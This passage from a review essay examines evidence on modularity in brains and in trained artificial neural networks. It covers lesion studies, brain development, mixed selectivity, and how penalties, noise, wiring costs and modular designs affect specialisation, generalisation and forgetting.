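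A stronger test would be to change modularity and see whether learning changes too. Finc and colleagues ran a partial version of this test, measuring modularity repeatedly during six weeks of memory training. The 21 people who practised a demanding task improved by 43 per cent on its harder version, compared with 24 per cent for the 21 who practised an easier task. Modularity rose over the six weeks, but the rise did not differ significantly between the groups. Among those who practised the demanding task, it also had almost no correlation with performance after training (0.08). Modularity may therefore rise as people become familiar with a task without causing their improvement.

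### How the brain's organisation develops

As children mature, some parts of the brain become more modular and others less. Pines, Larsen and colleagues (2022), in *Dissociable multi-scale patterns of development in personalized brain networks*, studied 693 people aged 8 to 23. They arranged brain networks along an axis from those for sensation and movement to association networks, which combine many kinds of information. With age, sensory and movement networks became more strongly coupled to other networks, and association networks became more separate. A network's position on the axis accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in these changes.

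Pines and colleagues call this axis a functional hierarchy. It is closest to the idea of hierarchy as a series of processing stages, but researchers derive it from similarities in the regions' patterns of correlated activity. Correlations have no direction, so the axis doesn't show that signals pass from one end to the other. It also doesn't show that smaller modules lie inside larger ones.

*Spatiotemporal dynamics of the human cortical functional hierarchy across the lifespan* (2026) traced the same axis in 33,247 people, from before full-term birth to age 80. Around birth, the main division in the brain's activity ran from front to back. The adult axis replaced it between infancy and about age four, and became the dominant pattern in adolescence. The difference between its two ends continued to grow until about age 32.

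Children's abilities improve over the same years, but so do their height and vocabulary, so a shared trend is weak evidence that one causes the other. Pines and colleagues also linked changes in the networks to executive function. The relationship differed between sensory and association networks, so executive function does not simply improve as the whole brain becomes more segregated.

### When damage affects one ability

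Brain damage can show that a person needs a region for an ability, whereas a scan only shows that the region is active. In 1861 the surgeon Paul Broca described a man who could say little more than "tan" but seemed to understand much of what people told him. An autopsy revealed damage to his left frontal lobe. A single case like this can't rule out the possibility that speaking is just harder than understanding and so more vulnerable to any damage.

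Double dissociations deal with this problem. Some people lose the ability to recognise faces but can still recognise many objects. In *What Is Special about Face Recognition?* (1997), Morris Moscovitch, Gordon Winocur and Marlene Behrmann described a man known as C.K., who had great difficulty with objects and words but recognised faces normally. If faces were simply harder to recognise than objects, brain damage should not produce both patterns.

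Brain injury can also impair language while sparing arithmetic. In *Agrammatic but Numerate* (2005), Rosemary Varley and colleagues tested three men with severe language impairments after damage to the left hemisphere. The men had trouble telling who did what to whom in sentences such as "The man killed the lion". Yet they could do arithmetic in which order mattered, such as subtracting a larger number from a smaller one. An adult can therefore lose much of their grammatical ability and still handle some other kinds of structure. The men had learned arithmetic before their injuries, so the study does not show that a child could learn it without language.

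Alexandra Woolgar and colleagues studied reasoning more generally in *Fluid Intelligence Is Supported by the Multiple-Demand System Not the Language System* (2018). The multiple-demand system is a set of frontal and parietal regions that become active in many kinds of difficult task. Among 80 patients, more damage to this system predicted worse performance on tests of reasoning with unfamiliar problems, but damage to the language system did not. This is better evidence for a specialised contribution to intelligence than any correlation between IQ and Q. But the system helps with many different tasks, so it isn't a module for one subject.

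A double dissociation can occur in a system without separate modules. In *Double Dissociation without Modularity* (1995), David Plaut damaged an artificial network that had learned to read words by way of their meanings. Damage to one set of connections made the network worse at abstract words than concrete ones, and severe damage to another set did the reverse. Yet the network had no separate modules for abstract and concrete words, because both kinds used both sets of connections, though to different degrees. C.K.'s case therefore shows that recognising faces and recognising objects depend on partly different resources, which need not be two self-contained systems.

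### When damage affects many abilities

A brain with specialised modules also needs ways to combine their work, so damage to regions that link modules should impair more abilities than damage within a single module. David Warren and colleagues tested this in *Network Measures Predict Neuropsychological Outcome after Brain Injury* (2014). They compared 19 patients with damage where several modules meet and 11 with damage to regions that had many links, mostly within one module. The first group had severe problems across many abilities, and the second had more limited problems.

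The comparison is useful because both groups had lost well-connected regions, so the number of links alone does not explain the result. But the study included only 30 patients, and strokes and tumours don't follow the boundaries researchers draw between brain regions. A lesion where systems meet may also cut long nerve fibres that pass nearby.

*Disruptions of Network Connectivity Predict Impairment in Multiple Behavioral Domains after Stroke* (2016), by Joshua Siegel and colleagues, compared how well the location of damage and changes in correlated activity across the brain predicted the problems of 132 stroke patients. Location better predicted problems with vision and movement, while changes in correlated activity better predicted memory problems. Both predicted attention and language problems well. So a map of local functions explains some abilities better than others, and memory seems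 to depend more on interaction between distant regions than vision or movement do.

### Living with one hemisphere

Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect an entire hemisphere of a child's brain to stop severe epilepsy. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* cites a study of people who had this surgery as evidence that close-to-normal cognition doesn't require two hemispheres. The study is *Intrinsic Functional Connectivity of the Brain in Adults with a Single Cerebral Hemisphere*, by Dorit Kliemann and colleagues (2019).

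Kliemann and colleagues scanned six adults who had had one hemisphere removed or disconnected in childhood. The remaining hemisphere contained the usual networks, and the links within each network were about as strong as in other people. Links between different networks were much stronger than usual in almost all of the six, so their brains were less segregated even though they kept the usual modules. The stronger links between networks may have helped them compensate, or may just be a consequence of losing half the brain.

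The six were unusually able for people who have had this surgery, and many others have serious disabilities. Epilepsy and its causes often harm a child's abilities before the operation, so it's difficult to separate that harm from the effects of losing a hemisphere. Even capable patients may have some impairment. Michael Granovetter and colleagues (2022), in *With Childhood Hemispherectomy, One Hemisphere Can Support—but Is Suboptimal for—Word and Face Recognition*, found that patients averaged more than 80 per cent correct on tests of both skills but did worse than other people. Which hemisphere they had lost made no significant difference.

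In most adults, language depends mainly on the left hemisphere, but a child who loses that hemisphere early can develop language in the right one. Such cases are strong evidence against the idea that each function has a fixed location. They are not evidence against modularity, because a function can be localised in each adult even if its location depends on what happened in childhood.

### Neural reuse

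In *Neural Reuse: A Fundamental Organizational Principle of the Brain* (2010), Michael Anderson argued that evolution and learning often put existing circuits to new uses. Reading, for example, is too recent for humans to have evolved a brain region for it, so it must depend on circuits that evolved for something else. If reuse is common, different abilities will share many regions and differ mainly in how those regions work together.

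Anderson reviewed 1,469 brain-imaging experiments in 11 domains, including language, memory, vision, emotion and movement. A typical region of the cortex was active in tasks from nine of the domains. Language tended to use more widely scattered regions than older abilities such as vision. He had predicted this, reasoning that when an ability evolved late, useful circuits would already exist in many parts of the brain.

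The number nine depends on how finely we divide the brain. If a region contains one group of neurons for language and another for movement, it will be active in both kinds of task even if no neuron takes part in both. Combining results from different people adds to the problem, because the same functional area lies in slightly different places in different brains. Anderson's review is good evidence against the idea that each large region has one job, but weaker evidence against the same idea for smaller regions. Activity in a region during a task also doesn't show that the task needs that region, and evidence from injuries is more useful for finding that out.

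### Neurons that respond to mixtures

Single neurons can combine information too. In *The Importance of Mixed Selectivity in Complex Cognitive Tasks* (2013), Mattia Rigotti and colleagues analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember two objects in order. Many neurons responded to one feature of the task in a way that depended on other features. For example, a neuron might respond strongly to a particular object only when it came first and only in one version of the task.

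Such mixtures make some computations easier. Suppose that one neuron signals a and another signals b, each of which is 0 or 1, and a third neuron has to report whether exactly one of them is 1. This is the XOR problem from the evolutionary experiments. If the third neuron can only add up weighted signals and compare the total with a threshold, it cannot solve the problem. Adding a neuron that responds to the product ab makes it easy, because

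a + b − 2ab

is 1 when exactly one signal is 1, and 0 otherwise.

The four combinations of two on/off signals, a and b, can be sorted into two groups in 16 ways, and a neuron that adds up the separate signals can produce 14 of them. With three signals, it can produce only 104 of 256. If the brain also has neurons that respond to each product of the signals, one more neuron that takes input from them all can produce all 256. These mixed responses therefore let a brain learn a new rule by changing only the connections to that last neuron.

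Rigotti and colleagues found that the population's activity distinguished nearly as many combinations as it could when the monkeys responded correctly. When the monkeys made mistakes, it distinguished fewer, although the neurons still carried information about the objects. This suggests that the mixtures were useful rather than noise, but a lapse of attention could have caused both the mistakes and the change in activity.

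But if neurons treat every combination as a separate case, what an animal learns about one will not carry over to others. Korte, Adriano and colleagues (2026) studied a related trade-off in *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning*, using artificial networks that learned one task and then another. When activity varied in many independent ways, networks with and without separate modules performed about equally well. When it varied in fewer ways, the modular network kept dissimilar tasks apart and let similar tasks share resources. The value of modules may therefore depend on how the neurons represent information.

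### Decision signals across the mouse brain

Until recently, researchers could record from only a few brain areas at once, usually the ones they already thought were important. In *A Brain-Wide Map of Neural Activity during Complex Behaviour* (2025), the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration between neuroscientists, avoided this bias by recording 621,733 neurons across 279 brain areas, using 139 mice in 12 laboratories. The mice saw a striped pattern on the left or right of a screen and turned a wheel to move it to the centre.

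Signals about the pattern appeared briefly in the well-known visual areas, then spread to parts of the midbrain and hindbrain that also signalled the mouse's choice. Activity related to the coming movement appeared almost everywhere, as did responses to the reward. In part of each session, the pattern appeared on one side 80 per cent of the time, so mice could do better by learning which side was more likely. A companion paper, *Brain-Wide Representations of Prior Information in Mouse Decision-Making* (2025), found signals of this expectation in 20 to 30 per cent of the areas, including some of the earliest visual areas.

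A signal can be present in an area that contributes nothing to the decision. Peter Zatka-Haas and colleagues had shown this with a similar task in *Sensory Coding and the Causal Impact of Mouse Cortex in a Visual Decision* (2021). They found movement-related activity across the whole upper surface of the cortex, then used light to switch off one small area at a time. Only switching off visual areas or one frontal area changed the mice's choices. Most of the widespread cortical activity was therefore unnecessary for the choice. It may carry information about the upcoming movement to other areas, so that they can prepare for its effects.

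### Specialised networks and the real disagreements

Defenders of modularity can cite networks that appear in almost every adult. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* lists separate human networks for language, reasoning about other people's minds and reasoning about physical objects. Mathematics and logic draw on the multiple-demand system. A network's location can vary. Some people depend mainly on the right hemisphere for language, but they still have a language network, with no apparent harm to their language ability.

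Evelina Fedorenko, Michael Behr and Nancy Kanwisher, in *Functional Specificity for High-Level Linguistic Processing in the Human Brain* (2011), located each participant's language regions separately by finding the places that responded more to sentences than to strings of meaningless words. Most of these regions responded little or not at all to arithmetic, memory tasks or music. Rebecca Saxe and Kanwisher studied social reasoning in *People Thinking about Thinking People* (2003). An area where the temporal and parietal lobes meet responded strongly to stories about a person's false belief, and much less to stories about an out-of-date photograph, which require similar logic but no thought about a mind.

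Locating regions in each person separately also helps to explain some of the overlap in Anderson's review. In *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca's Area* (2012), Fedorenko, John Duncan and Kanwisher found that one part of Broca's area responded to language while a neighbouring part responded to many kinds of difficult task. Averaging over several people would blur the two parts together and make the whole area appear to handle both language and other difficult tasks.

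Much of the apparent conflict disappears once we specify the scale. A specialised network can contain neurons with mixed selectivity. For example, a neuron in the language network could respond to a mixture of a word's meaning and its place in a sentence. Specialised networks are also compatible with reuse, since the multiple-demand system is reused across tasks and the language network could have evolved from circuits with other functions. Brain-wide decision signals are compatible with specialisation if the decision depends on those signals in only a few areas.

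Two disagreements are harder to resolve. The first concerns reuse, the idea that almost every part of the cortex takes part in many unrelated abilities. If this is right, the language network should respond to more than language, but so far it seems to respond to little else. The tests cover only a limited set of tasks, so others could still reveal another function. The second disagreement concerns Fodor's claim that perceptual modules cannot use knowledge held elsewhere in the mind. Signals of expectation in the earliest visual areas of mice are evidence against that claim, but not against the looser idea that those areas specialise in vision.

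These findings don't show whether intelligence needs specialised networks, because researchers have hardly anyone without them to test. Almost every adult has them, and even people who grew up with one hemisphere had the usual set.

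## Modules in trained networks: when they form and what they do

Researchers can train artificial networks with and without modules and disable any part they choose, whereas they can find hardly any people without specialised brain networks. Training by gradient descent also rules out some of the usual explanations for modules, because it does not select for evolvability and does not penalise connections unless researchers add a penalty. Any modules must therefore come from the task, the data, the type of unit or the method of training.

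### Clusters of units that share tasks

In 2019 Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues trained a recurrent network, in which units send signals back to one another, on 20 tasks that neuroscientists often give to animals. Some required responding towards or away from a stimulus. Others required comparing two stimuli or remembering one during a delay. All the tasks used the same inputs and outputs, and an extra input indicated which task to perform.

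The researchers measured how much each unit's activity varied across the conditions of each task. To compare tasks A and B, they calculated

(V_A − V_B) / (V_A + V_B)

for each unit, where V is the variance of its activity. A unit with a variance of 0.9 in task A and 0.1 in task B scores 0.8, while a unit with equal variances scores 0.

The network's 256 units formed about 15 clusters, each active in a different set of tasks. Disabling one cluster mainly harmed the tasks that required responding away from the stimulus. Another cluster helped compare stimuli with or without a delay, so the clusters seemed to match steps that tasks shared rather than whole tasks. The network could also perform some tasks when the researchers gave it a combination of the instructions for other tasks. For example, it could respond away from a stimulus after a delay when they added the instructions for responding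 away immediately and for responding towards after a delay, then subtracted the instruction for responding towards immediately.

Clusters did not form in every network. Yang and colleagues trained 256 networks with different designs and found that the activation function, which each unit applies to its total input, affected clustering most. When this function could rise without limit, more than 80 per cent of networks formed more than five clusters. When it levelled off, about 80 per cent formed only two, the fewest that the method could report. The researchers could not explain this difference.

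Saha and colleagues later compared the two types of network on one pair of tasks. With softplus, a function that rises without limit, 74 per cent of the units specialised in one of the two tasks. With tanh, which levels off, only 30 per cent did. Disabling the specialised units produced a clear double dissociation in the softplus network, with a score of 0.59. The tanh network scored only 0.08, even after a careful search for better groups of units. This is the network mentioned earlier, whose tasks separated only when the researchers transformed its space of activity.

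Even under the widest class of transformations, the tanh network separated the tasks less well than the softplus network, scoring 0.47 compared with 0.70. The type of unit therefore seems to affect both how much the network separates its tasks and whether we can see the separation in single units.

Saha and colleagues found a similar pattern in networks trained on images. The same units carried information about an image's content and its style, but the researchers could find separate directions of activity for each. They tested these directions by searching for similar images in a collection where every picture had 99 others with the same content and 99 with the same style. The results show that the two kinds of information are separable, but this is weaker evidence than disabling a part and seeing one ability fail, because a network may contain information that it does not use.

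Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, applied the more direct test to networks trained to recognise both faces and objects. Removing the units that mattered most for faces harmed face recognition more than object recognition, and removing those that mattered most for objects did the reverse. The network's design did not include separate systems for the two tasks. Other visual categories also separated, to varying degrees. The experiment shows that learning can produce specialisation without a special pressure for it, but not how well the network would have performed without the separation.

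### Separate skills without reuse

A modular system could learn a skill once and use it wherever needed. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2021), Róbert Csordás, Sjoerd van Steenkiste and Jürgen Schmidhuber tested whether ordinary networks do this. They trained a network, froze its weights, and searched for the smallest set of weights that could still perform one part of the task. They then compared the sets for different parts to see which weights those parts shared.

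The networks often used different weights for different operations, such as addition and multiplication. But they also tended to use different weights for the same operation when the numbers arrived at different inputs, so they learned addition twice. This specialisation lacks the main benefit people expect from modules, which is that an improvement or a new use in one place should carry over to others.

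Yang and colleagues' networks did share clusters between tasks, possibly because all the tasks used the same inputs and outputs, so a shared step could receive its information in the same form each time. In Csordás and colleagues' addition task, reuse would have required the network to bring numbers from different inputs to the same place, and ordinary training does not directly reward this.

### Modules in the weights

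All these tests looked for modules in what a network does, but in *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), Daniel Filan and colleagues looked for them in its connections. They treated the absolute value of each weight as the strength of a connection and divided the units into groups so that the connections between groups were as weak as possible.

Trained networks usually divided more cleanly than networks with random starting weights. Many also divided more cleanly than networks with the same weights shuffled, so their clusters did not come just from having a few large weights and many small ones. But a clean division, like a high Q score, does not show what each group does.

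Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, tested the effects of favouring sparse connections during training. Their main network had three hidden layers of 300 units. It received two seven-digit binary numbers, a and b, and had to compute a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b) at separate outputs.

They added a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, known as L1 regularisation. Reducing a weight from 0.01 to zero lowers this penalty by 0.01. Under the more common penalty on squared weights, known as L2 regularisation or weight decay, the same change lowers the penalty by only 0.0001. L1 therefore removes many small weights that weight decay would leave in place.

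After training, the researchers silenced the weights one at a time and measured the effect on each calculation. For each calculation, they then kept the weights with the largest effects, up to about a quarter of each layer, and silenced the rest together. With a strong enough L1 penalty, the remaining weights performed the calculation they were chosen for almost as well as the whole network did, and performed the others less well. Without a penalty, the selected sets contained more weights and did not fully preserve the calculation. Weight decay also produced larger and less specialised sets of weights than L1 did.

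Specialisation was strongest near the output. Shi and colleagues scored how far the weights' importance was concentrated on single calculations. In the last of the three inner layers, the median score at the end of training was 0.28 without a penalty and 0.88 with a strong one. The first layer remained much less specialised. The design may partly explain this pattern, because each calculation had its own outputs, so later weights could easily contribute to just one calculation. The method can also miss backup routes, since silencing one of two equivalent weights may have little effect.

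The researchers could reuse the parts to compute a(a + b) without further training. They passed a and b to the addition part, then passed the result and a to the multiplication part. They also computed a² and ab separately and added them. With the two strongest penalties tested, both methods were at least as accurate as the whole network on this calculation. But the researchers chose the steps and carried the results between the parts, so the experiment did not test whether the network would by itself reuse what it had learned, which was the question Csordás and colleagues asked.

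Giving a² or b² five times its usual weight in training improved that calculation but harmed the others on average. Giving the same extra weight to ab or a(a + b) improved all five calculations, so the parts did not simply compete for space.

Yang and colleagues had also tried L1 penalties, which affected the number of clusters much less than the type of unit did. The studies used different networks, tasks and penalty strengths. Yang and colleagues also grouped units, while Shi and colleagues selected weights, and a penalty could make the weights more specialised without producing more clusters of units.

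### Why some kinds of noise produce modules

In Qian and colleagues' task with four inputs (x₁ to x₄) and four outputs, each output was a different randomly generated function of one input. The network had three fully connected inner layers of 32 units. It formed separate channels when the noise grew with activity, but not when the noise was constant in size. A short calculation explains much of the difference.

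Suppose that a unit has activity h and that random noise changes it by η. A connection with weight w then passes an error of wη to the next layer. If the variance of the noise is σ²|h|^α, the expected squared error from this unit, summed over its outgoing connections, is

σ² |h|^α Σ w².

This quantity adds to the error on the task, so training tends to reduce it. When α = 0, the noise has the same size whatever the unit's activity, and the expression becomes σ² Σ w². Constant noise is therefore equivalent to weight decay. When α is 1 (as in the Poisson noise often used to describe real neurons) or 2, the expression is the product of the unit's squared outgoing weights and a measure of its activity. A unit then adds much to the error only if it is both active and strongly connected to the next layer.

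A network with two inputs, x and y, and two inner units shows why weight decay does not produce modules. The network only has to pass x and y to separate outputs. It can give each input its own inner unit, with an outgoing weight of 1 from each unit. It can also mix the inputs, so that the inner units carry (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2, and then separate them with four outgoing weights of size 1/√2. The squared outgoing weights add up to 2 in both cases, so weight decay does not push training from the mixed solution to the separate one.

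Noise that grows with activity does not help either if the units are linear, so that their output is proportional to their input. With α = 2, the penalty is x² + y² for the separate solution and (x + y)²/2 + (x − y)²/2 for the mixed one, and these are equal.

The tie can break if activity cannot fall below zero. Suppose x and y are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The mixed network then has to add a constant to x − y to keep it positive, and the constant makes that unit more active. The average costs, in units of σ², are as follows:

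| | Separate channels | Mixed channels |
|---|---|---|
| Constant noise | 2 | 2 |
| Noise with α = 2, linear units | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Noise with α = 2, activity cannot fall below zero | 0.67 | 1.17 |

This example is much simpler than the real networks, whose units could have slightly negative activity. Adding a third inner unit to carry the negative values of x − y could also restore the tie. Qian and colleagues could not solve the nonlinear case exactly, but their experiments agreed with the general argument. Modules formed in networks with nonlinear units when α was 1 or 2, but not in a linear network with α = 2.

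The researchers then removed the noise and added the corresponding penalty directly to the loss. Modules still formed, so randomness was not essential. Noise strong enough to produce very clear modules also made the network less accurate, which a direct penalty avoids. Modules were less distinct with tanh and similar activation functions, because a unit whose output has levelled off hardly responds to changes in its input. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding about types of unit, although they used different tasks and did not add this penalty.

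Penalising activity alone also produced modules, but it left some units permanently silent. The combined penalty avoids this because it barely penalises activity in a unit with very small outgoing weights, so the unit can become useful again. Dropout, which switches off units at random during training, also produced modules. Switching off a unit causes an error that grows with the unit's activity, so dropout resembles noise with α = 2.

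Qian and colleagues also gave the network tasks that required some mixing. When it had to combine two of the inputs before applying the curves, it did so in the first layer and kept four separate channels afterwards. When it had to combine two of the results, it kept the channels separate until the last layer. The penalty therefore confined the mixing to the layer where the task required it.

Whether separation saves energy also depends on how the inputs vary together. *Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations Depends on Task Variable Range Independence* derives conditions for modules in networks that use little energy and whose activity is never negative. Roughly, separate units are favoured if each variable can reach its extreme values whatever values the others take, but a mixed code can use less energy if some combinations of extremes never occur. *Modular representations emerge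 in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks* finds that single units specialise only for some initial arrangements of the input. The same learning rule can therefore produce either modules or mixed units, depending on the inputs.

### How much data it takes to find the modules

The penalty favors the modular solution, but the network still needs enough data to learn that the task is modular. To learn that the first output does not depend on x₂, it needs examples that show what happens to that output when x₂ changes. In random data the other inputs change too, so the network needs several examples that lie close together to separate each input's effect.

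Qian and colleagues estimated how many examples this takes. Suppose there are D inputs, each with a range of length L, and that the curves look almost straight over a distance Δ. The network needs about βD examples within a small region of width Δ, where β allows for error. That region occupies only (Δ/L)^D of the whole space, so the total number of examples is about

N = βD (L/Δ)^D.

If β = 2 and L/Δ = 5, the formula gives 10 examples for one input, 5,000 for four and 6.25 million for eight. A learner that already knew that each output depends on only one input would need about 10 examples in all three cases, because each example gives information about every curve. The experiments showed the same exponential growth.

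The estimate applies to a learner that treats every smooth function as possible and receives its examples at random. An animal can often do better by changing one thing at a time. If it turns a handle and only one of eight lights responds, it learns something about all eight lights without waiting for nearly identical situations to recur. The exponential requirement is a serious problem for networks that learn passively from random data, but it does not apply to every way of discovering modules.

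### Many tasks and few units

Modules might also form because a network has too few units for its tasks. Wu and Gu (2024), in *Emergence of Modular Structure in the Recurrent Neural Network*, trained networks of different sizes on up to 20 of the tasks that Yang and colleagues used. They calculated Q scores from the absolute values of the weights. Modularity rose with the number of tasks in networks with 16 or 25 units, but had no clear relationship with the number of tasks in networks with 32 or 64 units.

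Wu and Gu suggest that modules let a small network reuse its limited circuits. However, the small networks had difficulty with the tasks, so the result shows that modules formed when networks were small, but not that they helped those networks perform better. To test whether modules help, researchers would have to compare small networks with the same number of units and tasks but different degrees of modularity.

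They also trained networks of 84 units that started with no connections and gained ten after every 500 batches of examples until they had 800. These growing networks became more modular than networks that had 800 connections from the beginning, whether the researchers placed the connections at random or made short ones more likely. Both groups ended with 800 connections, so final sparsity cannot explain the difference, although the growing networks were sparser for most of their training.

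The order in which a network learns tasks may also matter. *Task-structured Modularity Emerges in Artificial Networks and Aligns with Brain Architecture* compares networks that learned one task, many tasks at once, or many tasks introduced gradually. The last group became the most modular and still performed well after the researchers removed selected connections. Networks shaped by many tasks also resembled brains more closely in their clustering and connection lengths than networks shaped only by spatial constraints. According to Shi and colleagues, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a learned modular pattern of connections could improve later learning even after the weights were reset, especially in networks with limited capacity. This is better evidence that modularity helps, because resetting the weights separates the effect of the connection pattern from that of the knowledge stored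 in the weights.

### The cost of long connections

Clune and colleagues had shown that a wiring cost can lead evolution to modules. Jascha Achterberg and colleagues applied a similar cost during gradient descent in *Spatially Embedded Recurrent Neural Networks Reveal Widespread Links between Structural and Functional Neuroscience Findings* (2023). They gave each unit a fixed position in a three-dimensional box and trained the network to remember a goal and then choose a move towards it. The penalty was

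Σ |w_ij| d_ij c_ij,

where d_ij is the distance between two units and c_ij measures how easily signals can travel between them by all the available routes. Long connections were therefore expensive, and the penalty also took the rest of the network into account.

The networks developed modules and short routes between distant units, as brains do. Units with similar roles tended to lie near one another, but many responded to a mixture of the goal and the available choices. So the same network had both modular wiring and mixed selectivity, which some neuroscientists treat as competing ideas.

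Penalizing wiring length may not be enough on its own to produce modules. Béna and Goodman point out that studies of this kind have had to add another penalty or training technique before modules appeared. Achterberg and colleagues added the communication term.

*Growing Brains in Recurrent Neural Networks for Multiple Cognitive Tasks* (Liu, Khona and colleagues, 2023) notes that networks trained on many cognitive tasks form functional clusters whose units are scattered in space. When long connections were penalised, these clusters became compact regions. L1 regularisation did not have this effect, as we would expect, because an L1 penalty depends only on the size of the weights and does not change when a unit moves. The spatial method also gave a better trade-off between accuracy and sparsity than L1.

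This distinction matters when we compare networks with brains. A function can occupy one compact region because its computation is separate, because short connections are favored, or for both reasons. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that learning many tasks can separate the functions, and that penalizing long connections can then bring the units for each function together.

### Networks built with modules

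To find out whether modules help, researchers can build them into a network before it learns anything. Qian and colleagues did this with functions of the form

f(x₁, x₂) = χ[ψ₁(x₁) + ψ₂(x₂)],

in which each input goes through its own function before the results combine. In the modular network, each input had a separate set of units in the first part of the network. A second network had the same number of layers and units but connected all of them. A third had the modular network's narrow shape but mixed the inputs in its first layer.

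One task was to learn a bell-shaped function of two inputs, whose value depends on x₁² + x₂². The networks were trained only on examples where both inputs had the same sign, then tested on examples where the signs differed. The modular network usually did almost as well on the test as in training, while the other two did much worse.

The modular network could do this because each module had been trained on both positive and negative values of its own input, and only the combination was new. The researchers found that each module computed the square of its input, up to a change of scale and an added constant. The fully connected network could have represented the same solution, but other solutions fit the training examples equally well.

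Modules ruled out many bad solutions, but in about two or three runs out of 20 the modular network still learned a function that fitted the training examples and produced a ridge in the untested area. In a simplified version of how this can happen, one module outputs x₁² for positive inputs and −x₁² for negative ones, and the other does the same for x₂. If the last part of the network ignores the sign of the total, the answer is right whenever both inputs have the same sign. When the signs differ, the two terms partly cancel and the answer is wrong.

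Qian and colleagues repeated the experiment with randomly generated waves instead of the hill, and the modular network again generalised far better. This is strong evidence that a suitable modular design can help with new combinations. But the researchers had built the exact structure of both tasks into the network, so the results are little evidence about tasks whose parts nobody knows.

The researchers also found that trained modules can make networks more resistant to noise. In a mixed network, the effects of irrelevant inputs cancel out, and noise disrupts this cancellation. Networks trained with the modular penalty performed better in noise than those trained with weight decay, and this advantage appeared at about the same amount of data as the modules did. However, the penalty was derived from the effect of this kind of noise, so it might have improved resistance in other ways.

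Modular designs have also worked on less artificial tasks. In *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation*, Zhang, Pitkow and Angelaki (2024) trained simulated agents to navigate to a target by trial and error. One agent had separate modules for estimating its situation, judging how good that situation was, and choosing an action. It learned and generalised better than agents with less specialised designs. The researchers again chose modules to match steps the task was known to need.

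*Modular Growth of Hierarchical Networks* (2024) added modules to a recurrent network while gradually making a memory task harder. This reduced the number of trained weights and training steps. The benefit came from coordinating growth with task difficulty, so the study does not show that the same modules would help if they were all present from the start.

### Modules that fail to specialise

A designer can give a network separate modules without deciding what each should do. *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (Sarthak Mittal, Yoshua Bengio and Guillaume Lajoie, 2022) tested this approach on data generated from a known set of rules, with one rule applying to each example. The study compared an ordinary network with networks that had several modules and a mechanism for choosing between them, much like the mixture-of-experts designs used in some language models.

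When the researchers supplied the correct choice of module for each example, modular networks did well, and their advantage tended to grow with the number of rules. When the networks had to learn the choice themselves, they often did worse. They sometimes relied on a few modules and neglected the rest, or had several modules that each learned a mixture of rules. The modules and the choice between them have to improve together, so a module that is slightly better at first receives more examples, improves further, and may leave the others with nothing to learn.

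The comparison separates the value of a good division of the task from the difficulty of finding it. A modular network may perform poorly because it has not divided the task properly, so a poor result does not show that modularity is useless. Good results from a network that was given the correct division by hand also do not show how well modular designs will work in practice.

In *Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally* (2024), Simon Schug and colleagues studied when a learner can find the right division into modules. A "teacher" network created each task by combining a few modules from a fixed set. A "student" network with a similar design had to learn from examples of some combinations and generalize to new ones. They proved that the student can recover the modules, up to a linear transformation, without seeing every combination.

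This requires that every module appear in the training tasks and that the tasks link the modules together. Suppose there are four modules, A, B, C and D, and the student sees only tasks that combine A with B or C with D. It may learn each pair correctly but represent the two pairs in incompatible ways, so that A and C do not work together. Adding a task that combines B with C links the pairs. Ten modules can form 45 pairs, but nine are enough to link them all in a chain.

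The student also must not have too much spare capacity. With many extra units or modules, it can fit the training tasks without recovering the teacher's modules, and may then fail on new combinations. In experiments, students generalised to new combinations when the conditions were met, but often failed otherwise.

These requirements are much less demanding than the exponential amount of data needed in Qian and colleagues' experiment, but Schug and colleagues' student networks started with a modular design of the right general form and received examples grouped by task. Both help to identify modules, and a network trained on an unlabelled mixture of experience may have neither.

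Béna and Goodman studied the role of wiring in the same problem. They found that two sub-networks with few connections between them usually failed to specialise. In their later experiments, specialisation also required an environment whose features were meaningfully separable. If two features always vary together, a network that tracks one also has information about the other, so dividing them between sub-networks brings no benefit.

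Scarce resources made specialisation more likely in their networks. If each module has plenty of units and can easily receive information from the other, both can learn both jobs. This is harder when the modules have fewer units or a narrower connection between them. Korte and colleagues add that specialisation in such networks can change over time. It falls when information becomes available everywhere and rises again when access is limited. The degree of specialisation may therefore vary even when the wiring is fixed.

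The modules that Qian and colleagues designed did specialise, but their inputs were completely separate until the later layers. Specialisation also depended on the modules' depth. When each module had only one layer, the shared layers after it computed some of what the modules could have computed. With two or more layers, the modules generally computed the correct curves themselves, even if the shared part of the network was deeper. Structural modules seem most likely to acquire separate functions when they receive different information and have enough capacity for their own part of the task, but too little information from elsewhere to do the other modules' parts.

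### Modules and forgetting

Ellefsen and colleagues' evolved networks retained old skills better when selection penalized connections, but it was unclear whether modularity or sparsity was responsible. Korte and colleagues tested the effect of modularity more directly by comparing a single group of 50 recurrent units with two separate groups of 25 that shared an output.

The networks learned task A, then task B, and then returned to task A. In each task, they had to learn where six plants belonged on a circular dial in summer and winter, with each plant's winter position a fixed angle from its summer one. Task B used new plants, and its angle was the same as in task A, slightly different or very different. Information about task A's plants went to one module, and information about task B's plants went to the other.

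Korte and colleagues also varied the size of the starting weights. Large starting weights lead to the "lazy" learning that failed on the random hierarchy model. With small ones, the networks develop activity that varies in fewer independent ways and depends more on the task. The researchers ran each condition on 305 sequences of trials from an experiment with people.

All the networks learned both tasks. With large starting weights, the modular and ordinary networks remembered task A about equally well. With very small starting weights, the ordinary network forgot much more of task A when the angle in task B was very different, and its answers shifted towards the rule for task B. The modular network forgot little in any condition.

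This fits the usual explanation of forgetting. When two tasks need different rules but use the same few directions of activity, learning one changes how the network performs the other. If activity has many independent directions, the network can use different ones for each task and avoid this interference without separate modules. But the size of the starting weights also affects how training proceeds, so the experiment does not prove that the number of directions caused the difference.

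The modular network had an important advantage in this comparison because its inputs went to the right module automatically, so it did not have to learn to tell the tasks apart. While it learned task B, the connections inside the module for task A received no input from the new plants, so training could do little to change them. Only the shared output could cause much interference. The comparison also covered only two tasks.

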